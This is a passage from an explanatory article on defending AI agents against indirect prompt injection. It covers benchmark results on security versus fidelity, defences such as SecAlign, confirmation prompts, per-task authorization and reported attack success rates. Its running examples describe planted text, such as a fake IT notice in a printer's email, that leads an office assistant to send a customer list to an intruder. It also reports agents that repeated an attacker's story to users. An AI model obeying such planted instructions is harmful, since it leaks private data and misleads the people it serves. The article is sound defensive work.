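- A list that includes Stanford means that the model handled the question as data.
- A list of only the original two universities means that the model ignored the question.

If the planted text were just an order to reply with a certain word, a correct list would look the same whether the model handled the text as data or ignored it.

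In the benchmark's 1,168 examples, models translate, edit, list or count things. Hermon and colleagues tested 15 models with several published defences and levels of reasoning, for a total of 48 configurations. They define security as the share of examples in which the model did not carry out the planted instruction, and fidelity as the share in which it did not ignore the text. No configuration scored high on both. The table gives results for two open models and the share of outputs that handled the planted text as data.

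| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity | Handled as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |

SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction, while DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the input. Their security scores on the smaller model are almost equal, but the model responds to planted questions differently under each defense. Among the examples where the undefended model had obeyed the planted question, the model with SecAlign treated the question as data in 54% and ignored it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, it treated the question as data in 27% and ignored it in 60%.

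The fidelity scores of the undefended models are misleadingly high. A model that only answers "California" has failed the task, but its output still counts towards fidelity because it differs from the answer of a model that ignored the question. By the last column, which is more informative, SecAlign made both models more faithful as well as more secure, so the trade-off is less strict than the paper's headline result suggests. DefensiveTokens did lose text in gaining security.

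Commercial models mostly fell between these extremes. GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% for security and 83.2% for fidelity, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% and 67.7%. On average, the highest common level of reasoning helped models resist the planted instruction, raising security by 12.6 points, but it did not help them keep the text, and fidelity fell by 0.9 points.

Hermon and colleagues also adapted 252 agent scenarios from InjecAgent, with the planted text inside tool outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 carried out none of the planted instructions, so an ordinary security test would have given them perfect scores. But they ignored text the task needed in 47%, 27% and 33% of scenarios, respectively. The undefended Llama models did worse on both measures, further evidence that a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other.

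Training can recover some of the lost text. The researchers retrained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer handling planted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which they left out of the training, the model ignored 16.8% of the planted texts, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed in fewer than 1% of cases. The result covers only one model, and none of the attacks in the benchmark adapted to the defences.

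A firm can use the same method to test its scanner and agent together. It could add a harmless sentence to the printer's email asking the employee to bring the signed quote on Thursday, then ask the assistant what the employee needs to bring. If the answer leaves out the quote, something in the system has dropped the sentence. How serious this is depends on the job. A translation service must not lose sentences, but a firm whose agent makes payments may prefer a lost sentence to a fraudulent transfer.

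### What makes a confirmation request useful

A user can stop a theft that the automatic checks have missed, but only if the request for approval contains something the user can judge. When the scanner flags an incoming email, the agent hasn't yet proposed an action, so asking the user whether to trust a suspicious paragraph is less useful than waiting to ask until the agent tries to send something.

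A poor request tells the employee that the agent needs to share a file to meet an IT requirement. The agent wrote this explanation after reading the attacker's notice, so it may just be repeating the attacker's story, as the coding agents did in Choi and colleagues' tests.

A useful approval request would show the name of the file, the number of customers in it and the recipient's full address. It could also show that nobody at the firm has written to this address before. The program should take these facts from the pending tool call and the firm's own records, not from the agent's description of them. After the employee approves, the program should run exactly the call it showed, because otherwise the agent could change the recipient before the call runs.

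For the false printer's address, the request could show the new address next to the one on file. An employee who saw only the new one would probably approve it, since few people remember a supplier's exact address.

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a safety agent that evaluates Gemini's proposed actions and is designed to require explicit confirmation before high-impact ones. For some sensitive actions, Gemini hands the browser to the user, who performs the step. This makes a misleading summary less likely to deceive the user, but takes more of their time.

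There is little public evidence on how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. A high approval rate wouldn't show that people aren't reading, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. In the running example, an employee who was asked about every alarm and always approved would be correct about 96% of the time, which gives people little reason to keep reading.

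A firm can measure how often people approve requests they should refuse by occasionally inserting a test request with an obviously wrong recipient and counting the approvals. It would need about 60 independent tests with no approvals to show that the approval rate for such requests is below 5%. It can also ask for approval less often, for example only when a message contains private data and goes to a new recipient.

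### Checking authority outside the text

A confirmation request still depends on the employee knowing whether the action is allowed. Since text alone can't prove that someone approved an action, the firm needs other evidence of who is asking and what that person may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to check both.

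Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorization determines whether a particular action is allowed. An agent may be properly signed in to the company's email and still have no permission to send the customer list. A program outside the model should therefore check every tool call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting the agent for the whole session because it signed in at the start.

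This check uses two kinds of record. The first traces the authority for the call from the employee, through the firm that set up the assistant, to the tool. The second traces where the information behind the call came from. If the assistant tries to send the customer list because of the IT notice, the first record shows that it is acting with the employee's access, and the second shows that the reason came from the printer's email, which can't authorize sending the list.

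Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate access uses it for someone who has none. Ordinary permissions often don't prevent it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a permission called "email.send" lets an agent send email but doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. The assistant needs this permission to answer the printer, but could also use it to send the customer list to an intruder.

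The alternative is to grant permission for a single task, specifying the allowed actions, files, recipients and time limit. For the brochure task, the permission could let the assistant read the printer's emails, check Thursday's calendar, open the brochure folder and send one message, with the draft attached, to the printer's address on file. These limits would prevent the theft of the customer list even if the notice had fooled the assistant.

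Turning an ordinary request into such precise limits is difficult, and the review describes the problem as unresolved. If a language model sets the limits, it should work from the employee's request before it reads the printer's email, so that planted text can't widen the permission. The limits will sometimes be too narrow. For example, a real change in a supplier's address would need a new approval.

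#### A spoofed email from the manager

Suppose the assistant finds an email in the manager's name that asks for the customer list before a board meeting at noon. The firm can check the email in three ways.

| Check | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in identity | Whether the email came from the manager's account | Whether the manager or an intruder was using the account |
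| Permissions tied to the user | Whether the employee and the manager may have the list | Whether the manager really asked for it |
| Approval by a separate channel | Whether the manager confirms the request, if the intruder doesn't control that channel | Whether the manager read the request carefully and may have the list |

The identity check stops an outsider who has only copied the manager's name, provided the program gets the sender's identity from the email service and not from the body of the email. An intruder who has taken over the manager's account passes this check, and also passes the permission check if the manager is allowed to see the list. Calling the manager on a number the firm already had, or sending a prompt to the manager's own phone, could still expose the fraud.

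These checks can be slow, and a manager preparing for a board meeting may not answer before noon. The firm can avoid some of the delay by having the assistant reply with a link to the list that opens only for people who sign in and have permission to see it. The real manager can then open the list at once. The link doesn't help against an intruder who can sign in as the manager, so the firm may still want a separate approval for the most sensitive files.

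Permission checks can also miss harm that comes from combining actions. The employee may be allowed to open the customer list and to email suppliers, but a program that checks these permissions separately could miss that the assistant is about to email the customer list to a supplier. Surapani and colleagues include this combination among their threats and identify limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

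### How often attacks get past both scanner and agent

When a scanner misses an attack and the firm has no other check, the outcome depends on whether the agent obeys the attacker's instructions. Model developers publish test results on this, often in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. The most recent results are much better than those from 2025.

Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection. Attacks on its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 0.7% of the time. A model that resists every attack in a limited test may still be vulnerable to others.

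OpenAI reported higher rates on its own tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones. In August, 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a real breach. They also can't be compared with Gray Swan's, because the attacks were different.

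In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. A firm should use the figures for the model and product it runs, because the same model can give very different results in different settings. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

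For a rough estimate, suppose the office assistant runs on GPT-6 Sol and the firm scans its tool outputs with Horizon-Labs. At a 1% false-positive rate, this scanner missed 17.8% of the attacks in Liu's AgentDojo test. If the scanner's misses are independent of the agent's failures, the share of attacks that get past both is

0.178 × 0.0287 ≈ 0.5%

With five attacks a day, about one would succeed every 39 days. Without the scanner, about one would succeed each week.

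Multiplying the rates relies on the strong assumption that an attack's chance of getting past the scanner is independent of its chance of working on the agent. In the LLMail-Inject contest, attacks that got past the defences were less likely to work on the agent, so multiplying the rates would have overstated the danger. But a forged approval in ordinary prose can be both hard for a scanner to detect and persuasive to an agent, so multiplying could also understate the danger. In the worst case, every attack that works on the agent also gets past the scanner, so 2.87% of attacks succeed and the scanner prevents no thefts.

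Repeated attempts aren't independent. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 through the screen had a separate 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 79% success rate after eight attempts. In Anthropic's tests, the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly on some targets but failed for a long time on others. The average success rate for single attempts can therefore hide a few tasks that are easy to attack, so a firm should test repeated attacks on the tasks where a theft would do the most harm.
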